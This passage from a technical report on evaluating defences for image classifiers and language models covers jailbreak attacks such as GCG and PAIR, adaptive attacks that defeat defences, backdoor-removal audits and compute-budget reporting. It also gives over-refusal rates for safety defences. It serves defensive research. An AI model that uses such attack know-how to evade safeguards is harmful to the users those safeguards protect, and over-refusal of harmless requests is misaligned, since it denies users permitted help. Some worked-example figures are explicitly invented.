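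The intended operating point also has to be one that a developer could find. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026), an audit of backdoor defences for image classifiers, gives a counterexample from the benchmark BackdoorBench, which tests ANP, a defence that prunes suspect neurons. BackdoorBench chooses ANP's pruning threshold using the attack success rate on the test set, which a real defender can't measure because they don't know the trigger. At that threshold, ANP lowered the accuracy of a model without a backdoor by 2.49 percentage points, compared with 6.44 points under a rule that didn't use the attack success rate.

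### Nine image defences, tested again

Researchers who protect image classifiers had much the same dispute some years earlier. An attacker changes a picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and the classifier gives the wrong answer. The standard defence is adversarial training, which adds no computation when the model later classifies a picture but makes training much slower. One strong version takes 150 to 200 times as long as ordinary training, according to *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024). Other researchers therefore proposed defences that do extra work on each picture, either cleaning it before classification or adjusting the model to it.

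Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, retested nine of these defences. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and let the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They measured robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the model still classifies correctly, both for each defence and for its static model, which is the same classifier with the test-time defence switched off.

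| Defence | Time per picture, relative to static model | Claimed robust accuracy | Re-measured | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF (adds a stabilising layer) | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| One-step learned purification | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Anti-adversary (raises the model's confidence) | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| AID-Purifier (uses a detector to clean the picture) | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
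| HD (shifts the picture to expose weak decisions) | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Closed-loop control (corrects activations) | 59× | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| ADP (removes noise with a generative model) | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Contrastive purification | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Self-supervised purification | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

The closed-loop figures are for a weaker attacker, who could change each value by only 2 steps. When Croce and colleagues rebuilt the closed-loop defence and repeated the original kind of test, they got 34.5 per cent rather than 50. An attack that took the defence into account lowered the figure to 5.6 per cent.

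All nine claims were too high. Four defences made an already robust model worse while taking between 2 and 407 times as long to run, and Anti-adversary made no difference. The other four improved on their static models, but those models had little or no robustness. ADP raised its static model's score from 0.0 to 33.7 per cent, but HD's static model reaches 63.0 per cent without any extra work per picture. On this evidence, a provider gets more protection from adversarial training than from ADP, however many pictures it processes.

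The mistakes behind the claims were often simple. Several teams created their attacked pictures against the static model and then tested the defended model on them. They used a standard test suite that returns the original picture whenever an attack fails. Because the static models were already fairly robust, most of the pictures were unchanged. SODEF scored 60.9 per cent on such a set and 52.2 per cent when every picture had been altered.

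Anti-adversary can pass a robustness test without protecting the model. It alters each picture to make the model more confident in the class it has already chosen, which almost never changes the class. The confidence scores then no longer guide attacks that rely on them, so the measured robustness rises. Croce and colleagues used an attack that uses only the chosen class, and measured robustness of 66.6 per cent both with and without the defence.

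The multipliers in the table compare running times, which are only sometimes proportional to the amount of computation. HD needs 21 forward and 20 backward passes. A backward pass that computes gradients for the image but not the weights takes about as much computation as a forward pass, so HD needs the equivalent of about 41 forward passes, close to the measured 46×. Self-supervised purification needs the equivalent of about 221, but its measured multiplier is 518×.

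### Why RobustBench left such defences out

RobustBench is a public benchmark that ranks robust image classifiers using one standard set of attacks. According to Croce and colleagues, it excludes models whose output gives an attack no gradient to follow, models that behave randomly, and models that run an optimisation while classifying. The standard attacks repeatedly estimate which small change to the image would hurt the model most. All three kinds of model can make those estimates unreliable without being any more robust, so the benchmark would overstate their robustness.

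The rules kept the ranking reliable, but they left many test-time defences without a common test, so developers continued to evaluate their own defences. Croce and colleagues thought the restrictions might hold back useful research. They recommended testing each test-time defence with several kinds of attack, including at least one designed for that defence. They also recommended checking that the tailored attack does better than the general ones, because a tailored attack that does worse probably has a fault.

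Later papers made more modest claims at much lower cost. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, present a defence called RFI that takes no longer than the base model. The developer runs the training pictures through the model once and records the features in front of its last layer. An eigendecomposition then splits the variation in those features into independent directions uᵢ, each with an amount of variation λᵢ. For a class c with output weights β_c, each direction gets the score

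λᵢ (β_cᵀ uᵢ)²,

which is high if the features vary a lot along that direction and the class depends on it. The developer keeps the K highest-scoring directions for each class and removes everything else from the output weights. Singh and colleagues call this a test-time defence, but the calculation happens once and changes the weights. In the terms used for language models above, it is a weight edit, which is why it adds nothing per picture.

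They compared RFI with two of the nine earlier defences on a robust CIFAR-10 model. The times are per image, measured on an A100 system with the same type of network.

| Defence | Milliseconds per picture | Accuracy on clean pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.378 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| RFI | 0.376 | 89.60% | 61.02% |
| SODEF | 0.734 | 89.68% | 57.23% |
| Anti-adversary | 2.974 | 89.69% | 58.70% |

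The undefended model is faster and more robust than both SODEF and Anti-adversary, so it dominates them. RFI dominates all three if only time and robust accuracy count, though its advantage may be smaller than it looks. Its robust accuracy of 61.02 per cent is for the best value of K, and with K set to the number of classes it was 60.72 per cent. These figures come from a suite of attacks, and a picture should count as robust only if it survives every attack, so the suite's result shouldn't exceed the result for any single attack in it. But one of those attacks alone left RFI at 60.38 per cent. The runs may have used different settings. If 60.38 is the better figure, RFI's gain over the undefended model is 0.85 points instead of 1.49.

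Kulkarni and Weng's IG-Defense classifies each image twice. The first classification is provisional, and the second keeps only the neurons that matter most for the provisional class. The developer ranks the neurons once beforehand, which takes between 2 and 28 minutes for 512 neurons, depending on the method. The paper reports an average gain on CIFAR-10 of 2.6 per cent with RobustBench's tests and 1.5 per cent under strong attacks designed against the defence, at twice the inference time. The first classification averages over n noisy copies of the image, so the defence needs n + 1 passes through the network. This is twice the computation only if n is 1, but the time may still only roughly double for larger n, because a GPU with spare capacity may process several copies almost as fast as one.

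The gains in successful claims have shrunk from tens of percentage points at hundreds of times the compute to one or two points at one or two times the compute. Gains that small are much easier to produce by accident, for instance by trying several settings on the test set.

### Two controls

Any evaluation of a test-time defence first needs a control like Croce and colleagues' column for the static model. The control only works if the undefended model faces an attack at least as strong. HD seemed to raise one static model's score from 45.0 to 54.1 per cent when both models faced pictures designed to fool the static model. Against pictures designed to fool the model with HD, the defended model scored 45.8 per cent, so nearly all of the nine-point gain came from the choice of attack.

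The second control is a simple baseline that uses the same extra compute. In the running example, a self-check adds 101 per cent to the compute. For almost the same compute, the developer could generate two answers to each prompt and refuse if either one is a refusal. Suppose a single answer is harmful for 30 per cent of attack prompts and refuses 2 per cent of harmless ones. If every attack prompt has the same chance of succeeding, independently on each attempt, both answers are harmful in 0.3² = 9 per cent of cases. If each prompt either always succeeds or never does, the rate stays at 30 per cent. Real prompts will fall between these cases, and refusals of harmless requests will rise to between 2 and 4 per cent. A self-check that lowers the attack success rate to 15 per cent may therefore be no better than generating two answers.

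Other defences need different baselines. Eight refusal demonstrations can be compared with eight harmless demonstrations of the same length, to test whether the refusals matter or a longer prompt would have disrupted the attack anyway. A defence that doubles the compute can be compared with an undefended model twice the size. For fine-tuning on safety examples, the matching control is a training run of the same length on ordinary examples. This control can be less safe than the original model, because fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens refusals. In that case, the usual before-and-after comparison understates the benefit of the safety examples.

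### The attacker's budget

A defence that is computationally demanding to run is also demanding to attack, and therefore to test. For ADP, Croce and colleagues ran a ten-step attack and averaged each step over 200 runs, because the defence adds random noise. That takes 2,000 runs of the defence per picture. Each run takes 176 times the computation of an ordinary classification, so the attack takes as much computation as about 350,000 classifications per picture, or 350 million for the 1,000 pictures in the test. For contrastive purification, they had to reduce the number of pictures processed together from 512 to 50 so that the test would fit on one graphics card. This moved the test away from the intended operating point, although they checked that it did not change the results of the original type of attack.

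A tester with a fixed amount of compute will therefore test a defence less thoroughly if it uses more compute per query. Enough compute for 1,000 ordinary classifications per picture allows 1,000 attempts against a static model but only five against ADP. If both models seem equally robust, the static model has withstood 200 times as many attempts. Such a comparison puts fine-tuning defences at a disadvantage, because a fine-tuned model takes no more compute to attack than the original.

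Randomness has a further effect if the attacker can try again. Suppose a defence blocks 90 per cent of attempts by a fresh random choice each time. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9ᵏ,

which is 65 per cent for ten attempts and 90 per cent for 22. A deterministic defence that blocks 90 per cent of prompts blocks the same ones every time, so repeating a prompt gains the attacker nothing. Both would score 10 per cent in a test with one attempt per prompt.

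Boreiko and colleagues used FLOPs to put the effort of different attacks on one scale. In the running example, GCG's 2,000 queries on the attacker's own copy of the model take 3.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, whether or not the developer has fine-tuned the model. Against SmoothLLM with ten copies of the prompt, each query takes ten times as many FLOPs, so the same budget allows only 200 queries. Comparing defences at equal attacker FLOPs, rather than equal queries, counts this extra compute in SmoothLLM's favour.

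The right way to measure an attacker's budget depends on how they use the model. Someone who attacks a downloaded model pays for all the computation, including any defence they choose to keep running. Someone who attacks a hosted model pays per query or per token, while the provider pays for the defence, so a limit on queries or money describes that attacker better than a limit on computation. An attacker may also prepare the attack on an undefended copy and then use it on the defended service, so that the defence adds no computation to the preparation. Researchers can cover these cases by reporting attack success at several budgets, in queries as well as FLOPs.

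Increasing the compute an attack needs is a weak benefit on its own. Ten perturbed copies would add 2.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs to the attack above. A provider with a million responses a day would use an extra 1.15 × 10²⁰ FLOPs every day, about 4,000 times as much, because it has to run the defence on harmless traffic too. The defence is only worth running if it stops attacks or the harm from each one is very large.

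### Attacks that the defence was not fitted to

A test can overstate how well a defence works even when the attacker has plenty of compute. If the developer fitted the defence to the same attacks used in the test, the result gives little evidence of how it handles new ones. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one behind SafeEnd) measured this effect for AlphaSteer, a steering defence that learns from examples when and how to push the activations towards refusal. They fitted AlphaSteer on a Mistral-7B model to one, two, three and then all six families of jailbreak, and tested each version on all six.

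Their measure was the StrongReject score, for which a separate model grades how harmful and how useful the answers are. Lower is safer. Three of the families, PAIR, TAP and FewShot, stayed out of the fitting until the last version, so their scores are comparable all the way down:

| Families used to fit the defence | PAIR | TAP | FewShot | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 62.86 | 65.49 | 40.59 | 56.3 |
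| GCG | 38.47 | 41.26 | 18.80 | 32.8 |
| GCG, AutoDAN | 37.45 | 38.38 | 16.67 | 30.8 |
| GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz | 35.66 | 36.72 | 16.38 | 29.6 |
| All six | 7.77 | 7.20 | 6.75 | 7.2 |

Fitting to GCG alone removed about two fifths of the harm from attacks that the defence had never seen. Fitting to two more families lowered the mean by only three more points, and it fell to 7.2 only when the three families being measured were added to the training data. The paper also reports averages of 32.29, 29.23 and 29.58 for one, two and three fitted families, but each covers only the families still unseen at that stage. An easier family dropped out between the second and third averages, so they seem to show no progress after the second fitted family.

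A developer who tested AlphaSteer only on the attack families used to train it would expect a score of about 6, but might get 30 on a new kind of attack. The experiment covers one defence on one small model, and it added the families in only one order. PAIR and TAP both use a language model to rewrite prompts, so fitting the defence to one might have provided much of the protection needed against the other.

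Fine-tuning can have the same weakness. Peng and colleagues' fine-tuned checker, for instance, was much less effective against altered versions of the attacks it had trained on. A fair comparison therefore requires giving both kinds of defence the same samples and withholding the same attack families from both.

Chen and colleagues' own defence uses no jailbreak prompts. They train a small network f on 2,000 ordinary, borderline and plainly harmful prompts. In one step, they search for directions that turn a refusing activation into a complying one. In the next, they train f so that following its gradient,

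h ← h + η ∇f(h),

moves such activations h back towards refusal and leaves harmless ones nearly where they were. The number η sets the size of each move. On Mistral-7B the mean score over the six families was 5.26, slightly better than AlphaSteer's 5.86 after fitting to all six.

They also tested this defence with attacks designed for it. On GCG, the undefended model scored 63.34 and the defended model scored 7.10 under the ordinary attack. The defended model's score rose to 12.55 when the attack took the defended model into account, and to 15.54 when it also used the steering network itself. Even at 15.54, the defence removes about three quarters of the harm, but the ordinary attack had given a score less than half as high. The paper reports adaptive results only for its own defence. Comparing the 15.54 with the 7.69 it lists on GCG for Circuit Breaker, a fine-tuning defence, would therefore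 be unfair, because Circuit Breaker's score might also rise under adaptive attacks.

These defences differ more in over-refusal than in safety. On Llama-3-8B, the mean scores of Circuit Breaker (3.85) and the steering network (4.01) differed negligibly. But Circuit Breaker refused 49.0 per cent of borderline harmless questions, compared with 16.6 per cent for the steering network and 7.4 per cent for the undefended model. All three are on the frontier for safety and over-refusal. The steering network dominates the other three defences tested: AlphaSteer, a weight edit and a form of latent adversarial training.

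### A twin without the backdoor

Papers on backdoor defences usually report how much accuracy the model loses along with the backdoor, and readers take the loss as the price of removing it. Part of that loss might occur on any model. In their audit, Xu and colleagues measured this part by training a twin of each poisoned model with the same data order, settings and random seed but almost no poison, too little to install the backdoor. They then applied the same defence to both. If P and T are the accuracies of the poisoned model and the twin before the defence, and P′ and T′ the accuracies after it, then

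reported cost = P − P′,

tare = T − T′.

The tare, named after the weight of an empty container, is what the defence costs when it has no backdoor to remove. These are the averages for one standard attack, BadNets, on CIFAR-10, in percentage points:

| Defence | Reported cost | Tare | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD (fine-tuning guided by a second model) | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
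| Neural Cleanse (repairs only if a detector fires) | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| SAU (unlearning) | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU (unlearning) | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |
| ANP (pruning) | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |

Across these six defences and fine-pruning, the mean reported accuracy loss was 2.34 points, and the mean loss on the clean twins (the tare) was 1.98 points. These means exclude an eighth defence, ABL, which severely damaged most of the twins. On average, most of the reported loss would also have occurred on a clean model, but the tare ranged from 13 per cent of the reported loss for fine-tuning to 194 per cent for SAU.

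Xu and colleagues warn against reading the last column as the true performance lost by removing the backdoor. The poisoned models started about 2 points below their twins, and a defence that brings every model to roughly the same level takes fewer points from one that starts lower. The researchers tried to correct for this using clean models they had deliberately weakened, either by training them on some wrong labels or by training them on too little data. The two methods gave corrections with opposite signs, so the loss from removing the backdoor remains unknown. The tare doesn't have this problem because it involves only the twin.

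The tare also matters to a developer who doesn't know whether a downloaded model has a backdoor. If the probability is p, the expected accuracy loss is

(1 − p) × tare + p × reported cost.

SAU has a lower reported loss than NAD, and it is the better choice if the model is certainly poisoned. If the probability of poisoning, p, is only 1 per cent, however, the expected loss is 2.69 points with SAU and 0.35 with NAD. NAD has the lower expected loss until p reaches about 77 per cent, far above what most developers would assume about a model they are considering for use.

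A defence can even appear to improve a model. For an attack called WaNet, fine-tuning raised the twin's accuracy by 1.99 points. Xu and colleagues traced this to the training schedule in BackdoorBench, which never lowered the learning rate for that attack and two others. This left the models undertrained, and fine-tuning continued their training. Changing only the schedule moved the mean tare of three defences from −1.84 points (a gain in accuracy) to +0.78 (a loss). For BadNets, the opposite change turned a loss of 0.50 points into a gain of 2.08. A fine-tuning defence can therefore raise an undertrained model's accuracy through ordinary training, while a test-time defence can't, so the starting model has to be properly trained before anyone compares the two.

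The amount of clean data also matters. Fine-pruning lowered a clean model's accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1 per cent of the training data and by 0.28 points with all of it, so an accuracy loss reported without a sample count is hard to compare with anything. The attack's strength also needs checking before any defence is applied. On WaNet, 3 of 11 poisoned models had attack success rates of only 37 to 75 per cent before any defence. A researcher who trained a single model could easily have got one of those and credited the defence with removing a backdoor that was weak from the start.

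Nearly all of this evidence comes from small image classifiers. Xu and colleagues include one exploratory test on Qwen2.5-7B, in which two defences lowered the poisoned model's MMLU score by 11.5 points and the twin's by about 10. They base no claim on this test because the defences ran at settings that nobody would deploy.

The same control works for test-time defences. Mo and colleagues' demonstrations lowered a poisoned Llama 2 model's accuracy on clean film reviews by 0.83 points. Running the same prompts on a Llama 2 model without the backdoor would show how much of that drop comes from the demonstrations alone, with no second round of defence training. For fine-tuning defences, the control requires repeating the model's training without the poison and then repeating the defence, which roughly doubles the experiment's compute. If the defence gives stable results, any clean model trained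 by the same recipe can replace the exact twin. For fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU, this substitute was off by 0.12 to 0.68 points on average, which is small enough to detect SAU's tare of 2.70 points but not fine-tuning's 0.13.

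## How to report compute budgets in a defence evaluation

Researchers can compare defences at equal budgets only if papers report what each defence used. Three broad evaluations show how much of this information is usually missing. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) provides a public benchmark of 100 harmful requests and a leaderboard for attacks and defences. A 2025 survey by Wang, Ji and colleagues proposed a framework for evaluating guardrails and applied it to 13 of them. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested five defences on models of up to 5 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a phone.

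| Cost | Chao and colleagues | Wang, Ji and colleagues | Wang, He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added latency | a warning, no figures | yes | yes |
| Added memory | no | yes | yes |
| Calls and tokens used by the defence | no | no | no |
| Set-up compute | no | no | no |
| Samples used by the defence | no | no | no |
| Over-refusal | yes | yes | no |
| Effort behind the attacks | queries and tokens | settings only | time, rounds and memory |

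### What the missing figures hide

JailbreakBench describes attacks in much more detail than defences. Against Vicuna-13B, an open chat model from 2023, PAIR took an average of 34 queries and 12,000 tokens per request, while GCG took 256,000 queries and 17 million tokens. For defences, Chao and colleagues report only attack success rates and refusals on 100 harmless requests. They say Erase-and-check appears to be the most solid defence and warn that some defences greatly increase inference time.

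JailbreakBench's version of Erase-and-check runs Llama Guard on about 20 shortened copies of each prompt. In the running example, a 7-billion-parameter model would have to process 10,000 tokens, which takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, or eleven times the compute of the undefended response. The leaderboard doesn't show this compute, but it could with little extra work, because JailbreakBench's software runs the defences itself and its files already have fields for each attack's queries and tokens.

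The guardrail framework covers security, efficiency and utility. It measures efficiency in two ways:

extra delay = mean response time with the guardrail − mean response time without it,

memory overhead = peak GPU memory with the guardrail − peak GPU memory without it.

SmoothLLM scores 0.99 out of 1 for memory and 0.82 for delay because it needs almost no extra memory and its copies of the prompt can run in parallel. Neither score reflects total computation, since the model has to answer every copy.

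Wang, Ji and colleagues also average five measures into one score: the attack success rate, the share of attacks that the guardrail itself lets through, delay, memory and false alarms. They first rescale each measure so that the best guardrail gets 1 and the worst gets 0. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, ranks last on this score when it checks prompts, although it lowered the mean attack success rate on Llama-3-8B the most, from 23.7 to 13.5 per cent. SmoothLLM ranks one place higher, with an attack success rate of 30.3 per cent.

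The ranking leaves out the undefended model, but we can estimate its score. It would get full marks for delay, memory and false alarms, 0.39 for attack success and 0 for attacks let through. Its average would be about 0.68, higher than the averages of seven of the 13 guardrails. Wang, Ji and colleagues also publish the separate scores and say that the best choice depends on the situation. These scores are more useful than the average because a developer can weight them to suit the service.

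In the small-model study, the missing figure is the cost of training. Wang, He and colleagues measured these averages on a server with A6000 graphics cards:

| Defence | Added latency (milliseconds) | Added memory (megabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity window (looks for unnatural passages with GPT-2) | 7.5 | 563 |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 3.3 | 2,886 |
| Retokenization | 29.6 | 8 |
| Self-Reminder | about 0 | 0 |
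| R2D2 (adversarial training) | 0 | 0 |

R2D2 repeatedly fine-tunes the model on a changing pool of attack prompts. The study describes it as the most efficient of the five defences for real-time inference and notes that it shifts computation to the training stage, but gives no figure for that stage. The prompts came from SimpleAdaptive, an attack that took an average of 8.7 minutes per prompt in the same study. Finding 100 prompts would therefore take roughly 14.5 hours, and R2D2 needs new ones as the model changes. A developer would want to know the total for training, because R2D2 cut the mean attack success rate on three vulnerable models from 58 to 10 per cent, although it barely helped against Crescendo, an attack that unfolds over several turns.

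### Why no single unit is enough

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) argues that no single indicator of efficiency is sufficient, and that researchers can misrepresent a model's efficiency, perhaps unknowingly, by reporting only the indicators that favour it. The paper compares three language model designs by parameter count, FLOPs and speed, and finds that their ranking reverses between indicators. One design, the Universal Transformer, reuses the same weights several times, so it has few parameters but does no less arithmetic. Another, the Switch Transformer, has many sets of weights but uses only a few for each token.

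The small-model measurements show a similar reversal. For a 500-token prompt, Llama Guard 3-1B needs about 10¹² FLOPs, the perplexity window about 1.2 × 10¹¹, and Retokenization almost none, but their measured latencies are in the opposite order. Retokenization is the slowest because it processes the text step by step before passing it to the model.

FLOP counts don't show this kind of delay. *The Framework Tax* (2023) points out that they ignore how far operations can run in parallel and often fail to predict efficiency in practice. *Design Automation for Fast, Lightweight, and Effective Deep Learning Models* (2022) adds that FLOP counts leave out the effects of memory access and the software library, and that papers define FLOPs inconsistently. That survey counts a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, whereas the 2N rule counts them as two, so two papers can report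 FLOP counts for the same run that differ by a factor of two.

Latency includes all these effects, but only for one set-up. For example, the reported latency for Llama Guard 3-1B is 3.3 milliseconds, but an A6000 needs three to four milliseconds to read the model's weights once, and a written verdict takes several reads. The measurement probably comes from batched prompts or leaves out part of the work, and the published cost table gives no batch size. Latency results for Self-Reminder vary even more. It adds about 0 milliseconds here, but 1.36 seconds in the jailbreak survey of May 2026.

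Accelerator-hours, the number of cards multiplied by the hours they run, depend on the type of card and how well the software uses it. Prices can change when the computation doesn't. If Anthropic had halved the price of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reported overhead of its first Constitutional Classifiers would have fallen from 23.7 to about 12 per cent. The number of calls doesn't reflect how long each call is, as the five defences in the running example showed.

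It's best to report raw quantities, above all the number of tokens each model reads and writes. Readers can convert these into FLOPs or prices, but they can't recover token counts from a price or a delay.

### A minimum report

The following twelve lines would let a reader reconstruct most of the compute budget. "Proposed here" marks lines not requested in any of the three evaluations.

| Line | Why readers need it | Origin |
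|---|---|---|
| Every model involved, with its size | converts tokens into FLOPs | common practice |
| Extra calls per response, mean and worst case | shows how long the slowest responses may take | proposed here |
| Tokens read and written by each model | gives the compute per response | Chao and colleagues, for attacks only |
| Added latency, with hardware and batch size | shows what users notice | Wang, Ji and colleagues, without batch size |
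| Peak memory, in set-up and in use | shows what hardware the defence needs | Wang, Ji and colleagues, in use only |
| Set-up FLOPs or accelerator-hours, including search | gives the cost before the first response | proposed here |
| Samples by kind, including selection and calibration | shows how much data the method needs | Perez and colleagues, for prompts |
| Results over repeated draws of the samples | separates real differences from luck | proposed here |
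| Cost on harmless and on attack traffic | prevents refusals from looking like savings | Wang, Ji and colleagues, for delay |
| Over-refusal | shows the harm to ordinary users | Chao and colleagues; Wang, Ji and colleagues |
| Attack budget | shows how hard the testers tried | Chao and colleagues |
| Assumed response volume | allows set-up and use to be added together | proposed here |

Reporting tokens for defences is clearly feasible, since *When LLM Defenses Backfire* did it for eleven of them on six models.

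Some of these lines need a precise definition. The worst-case number of calls can be far above the mean. In Anthropic's latest cascade, the mean is 0.055 extra calls and the worst case is one. Harmless prompts can also need more checks than harmful ones. If Erase-and-check stops as soon as it finds a harmful version, a harmful prompt may need only one check, but a harmless prompt always needs all of them.

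Peak memory matters most during set-up. Full fine-tuning with the usual optimiser needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight to store the weight, its gradient and the optimiser's running averages. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 128 gigabytes, which is too much for a single 80-gigabyte card, even though such a card would finish the arithmetic in less than two minutes.

Set-up compute should include compute spent on settings that were tried and discarded, but not on repeated draws made only to measure the spread of results. These draws count as evaluation compute, because someone who deploys the defence doesn't need to repeat them.

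The attack budget needs the same care, because published query counts for one attack can differ more than 100-fold. The JBShield paper puts GCG at about 2,000 queries per prompt, while Chao and colleagues count 256,000 (512 candidate strings at each of 500 steps). Processing their 17 million tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model would take 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, 85 times the estimate for GCG in the running example.

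Attacks can also require set-up work that the reported budget omits. In JailbreakBench, an attack combining a prompt template with random search succeeded on 90 per cent of requests against Llama-2, using an average of 25 queries. That average excludes the queries used to develop the template and find a good starting string. The line should also record whether the attackers took the defence into account. JailbreakBench's defence results come from prompts made against the undefended model, and Chao and colleagues acknowledge that such tests give only a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate.

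### The report filled in for two defences

Suppose a developer of the 8-billion-parameter model in the running example is choosing between a steering vector calculated from eight pairs and fine-tuning on 500 samples. Values marked † are invented, and the rest follow from them or from the running example.

| Line | Steering vector | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 8B target | 8B target; 70B model writes the samples |
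| Extra calls, mean and worst case | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Extra tokens per harmless response | 0 read, 6 written† | 0 read, 0 written† |
| Added latency, one H100, batch size 1 | 0.03 seconds | 0 |
| Added memory in use | 8 kilobytes | 0 |
| Peak memory in set-up | about 16 gigabytes | about 140 gigabytes |
| Set-up compute, including search | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs | 1.46 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs |
| Time on one H100 at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second | 18 minutes | 61 minutes |
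| Samples that build the defence | 16 prompts | 500 machine-written pairs |
| Samples that choose the settings | 200 prompts | 400 prompts, 14,042 benchmark questions |
| Draws of the samples | 10† | 10† |
| Attack success rate, mean and standard deviation (undefended: 60%†) | 12%†, 4 points† | 8%†, 3 points† |
| Tokens written per attack prompt (undefended: 188) | 54 | 42 |
| Over-refusal on borderline requests (undefended: 7%†) | 9%† | 14%† |
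| Attack budget per request, adaptive | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs† | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs† |
| Assumed volume | 30 million responses† | 30 million responses† |

The steering vector's set-up consists of the search over 160 settings described earlier and a final test. The fine-tuning figure is the total given earlier for 20 training runs. Its 140 gigabytes are for the 70-billion-parameter model that writes the samples.

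A paper that reported only "eight pairs" (16 prompts) and "500 samples" would make fine-tuning look more than 30 times as compute-intensive as the steering vector. The steering vector's full set-up actually takes about a third as much compute as fine-tuning. Fine-tuning protects better by four percentage points. With ten draws each, the standard error of that difference is √(4²/10 + 3²/10) ≈ 1.6 points, so the difference is probably not due to chance. Fine-tuning also refuses five percentage points more of the borderline requests, and a developer has to decide which difference matters more.

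The token counts for attack prompts assume 300 tokens for a harmful answer and 20 for a refusal. On these prompts alone, both defences would seem to save about a fifth of the compute. Wang, Ji and colleagues measured the same effect on attack prompts, where most guardrails that check the prompt first added negligible delay or even reduced it.

### How the choice changes with the situation

The steering vector takes 1.0 × 10¹⁸ fewer FLOPs to set up, but its six extra tokens add 9.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs to each response. It therefore uses less total compute only up to about 10.6 million responses. The count restarts each time a new kind of attack makes the developer repeat the set-up.

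| Responses a day | Set-up repeated | Responses between set-ups | Defence with less total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | once a year | 365,000 | steering vector |
| 1 million | every month | 30 million | fine-tuning |
| 1 million | every week | 7 million | steering vector |
| 1 million | every week, same settings | 7 million | fine-tuning |

In the last row, the developer keeps the layer, strength and training settings from the first search. Each update then needs only new samples, one calculation or training run, and one test. The difference in set-up compute falls to 8.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, and the break-even volume falls to about 890,000 responses. Whether the old settings still work against a new attack therefore matters as much as how often new attacks appear.

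Batch size can also change which defence is the better choice. An H100 that answers one request at a time needs about 5 milliseconds to write a token. Six extra tokens then take 0.03 seconds of card time, and fine-tuning breaks even after about 85,000 responses instead of 10.6 million. The 10.6 million figure is based on FLOPs and applies to a server that batches enough requests to keep the card's arithmetic units busy. A small service that pays for the card by the second and has too little traffic to form batches may be much closer to 85,000.

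Set-up compute costs little for both defences, and at three dollars an hour the difference between them is about two dollars. Reporting compute is useful here because it lets the developer see that compute hardly matters for this pair, and that the choice should depend mainly on attack success and over-refusal.

Access to the model may determine the choice of defence before any of these calculations. A company that uses the model through a web service can't apply a steering vector, because that requires control over the model's activations while it runs. The company can fine-tune only if the provider offers fine-tuning. Otherwise it has to use demonstrations or a separate checker, and the report should compare those. For a developer who releases the weights, fine-tuning is the better choice, since an attacker can run the model without a steering vector or a separate checker.

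### The burden on small research groups

Most of the twelve lines require little more than record-keeping, because researchers already know which models they ran, how many settings they tried and where their samples came from, and the software can log tokens and time. A research group with one graphics card could still reasonably object that twelve lines are too many, and that reviewers would come to treat a missing line as a fault.

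Repeated draws and strong attacks take compute. For the fine-tuning defence above, nine further training runs and their attack tests would take about 18 minutes on an H100. For a trained defence that needs 15 hours per run, they would take more than five days. Attacks can take many hours even on small models. In the study by Wang, He and colleagues, GCG took an average of 19.7 minutes per question, so one pass over their 70 questions takes 23 hours for a single model. This is not a reason to leave out the attack budget, because a sound evaluation needs strong attacks whether or not the researchers report the compute used.

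Smaller tests use less compute but are less precise. Wang, He and colleagues used 70 questions, about a sixth as many as SORRY-Bench, another collection of harmful requests. Across models, the success rates of plain harmful requests on the two sets had a correlation of 0.94 for requests about crimes and 0.75 for requests for professional advice. Seventy questions therefore seem enough to separate strong models from weak ones. But they are too few to separate similar defences, because at an attack success rate of 10 per cent the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of 3.6 points. A test of this size could easily miss the four-point difference in the worked example.

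Groups that can't measure a line should write "not measured" instead of leaving it out or entering zero. R2D2's entry would then read "0 in use, set-up not measured", which nobody could mistake for a defence without a cost. A group with very little time could publish five items:

- the size of each model and the tokens it reads and writes per harmless response, with and without the defence;
- accelerator-hours for the whole set-up, including discarded settings, with the type and number of cards;
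- every sample that influenced the defence, divided by use;
- over-refusal, with and without the defence;
- the attack success rate, with the attack's budget and whether it took the defence into account.

Readers can work out FLOPs, approximate prices and the break-even volume from the first two items. The short version leaves out worst cases, memory, the effect of batching and the spread between draws, so it can't support a claim that one defence is slightly better than another. It is still short enough for a paper's abstract or a table caption. For the steering vector above, with its partly invented values, it would read:

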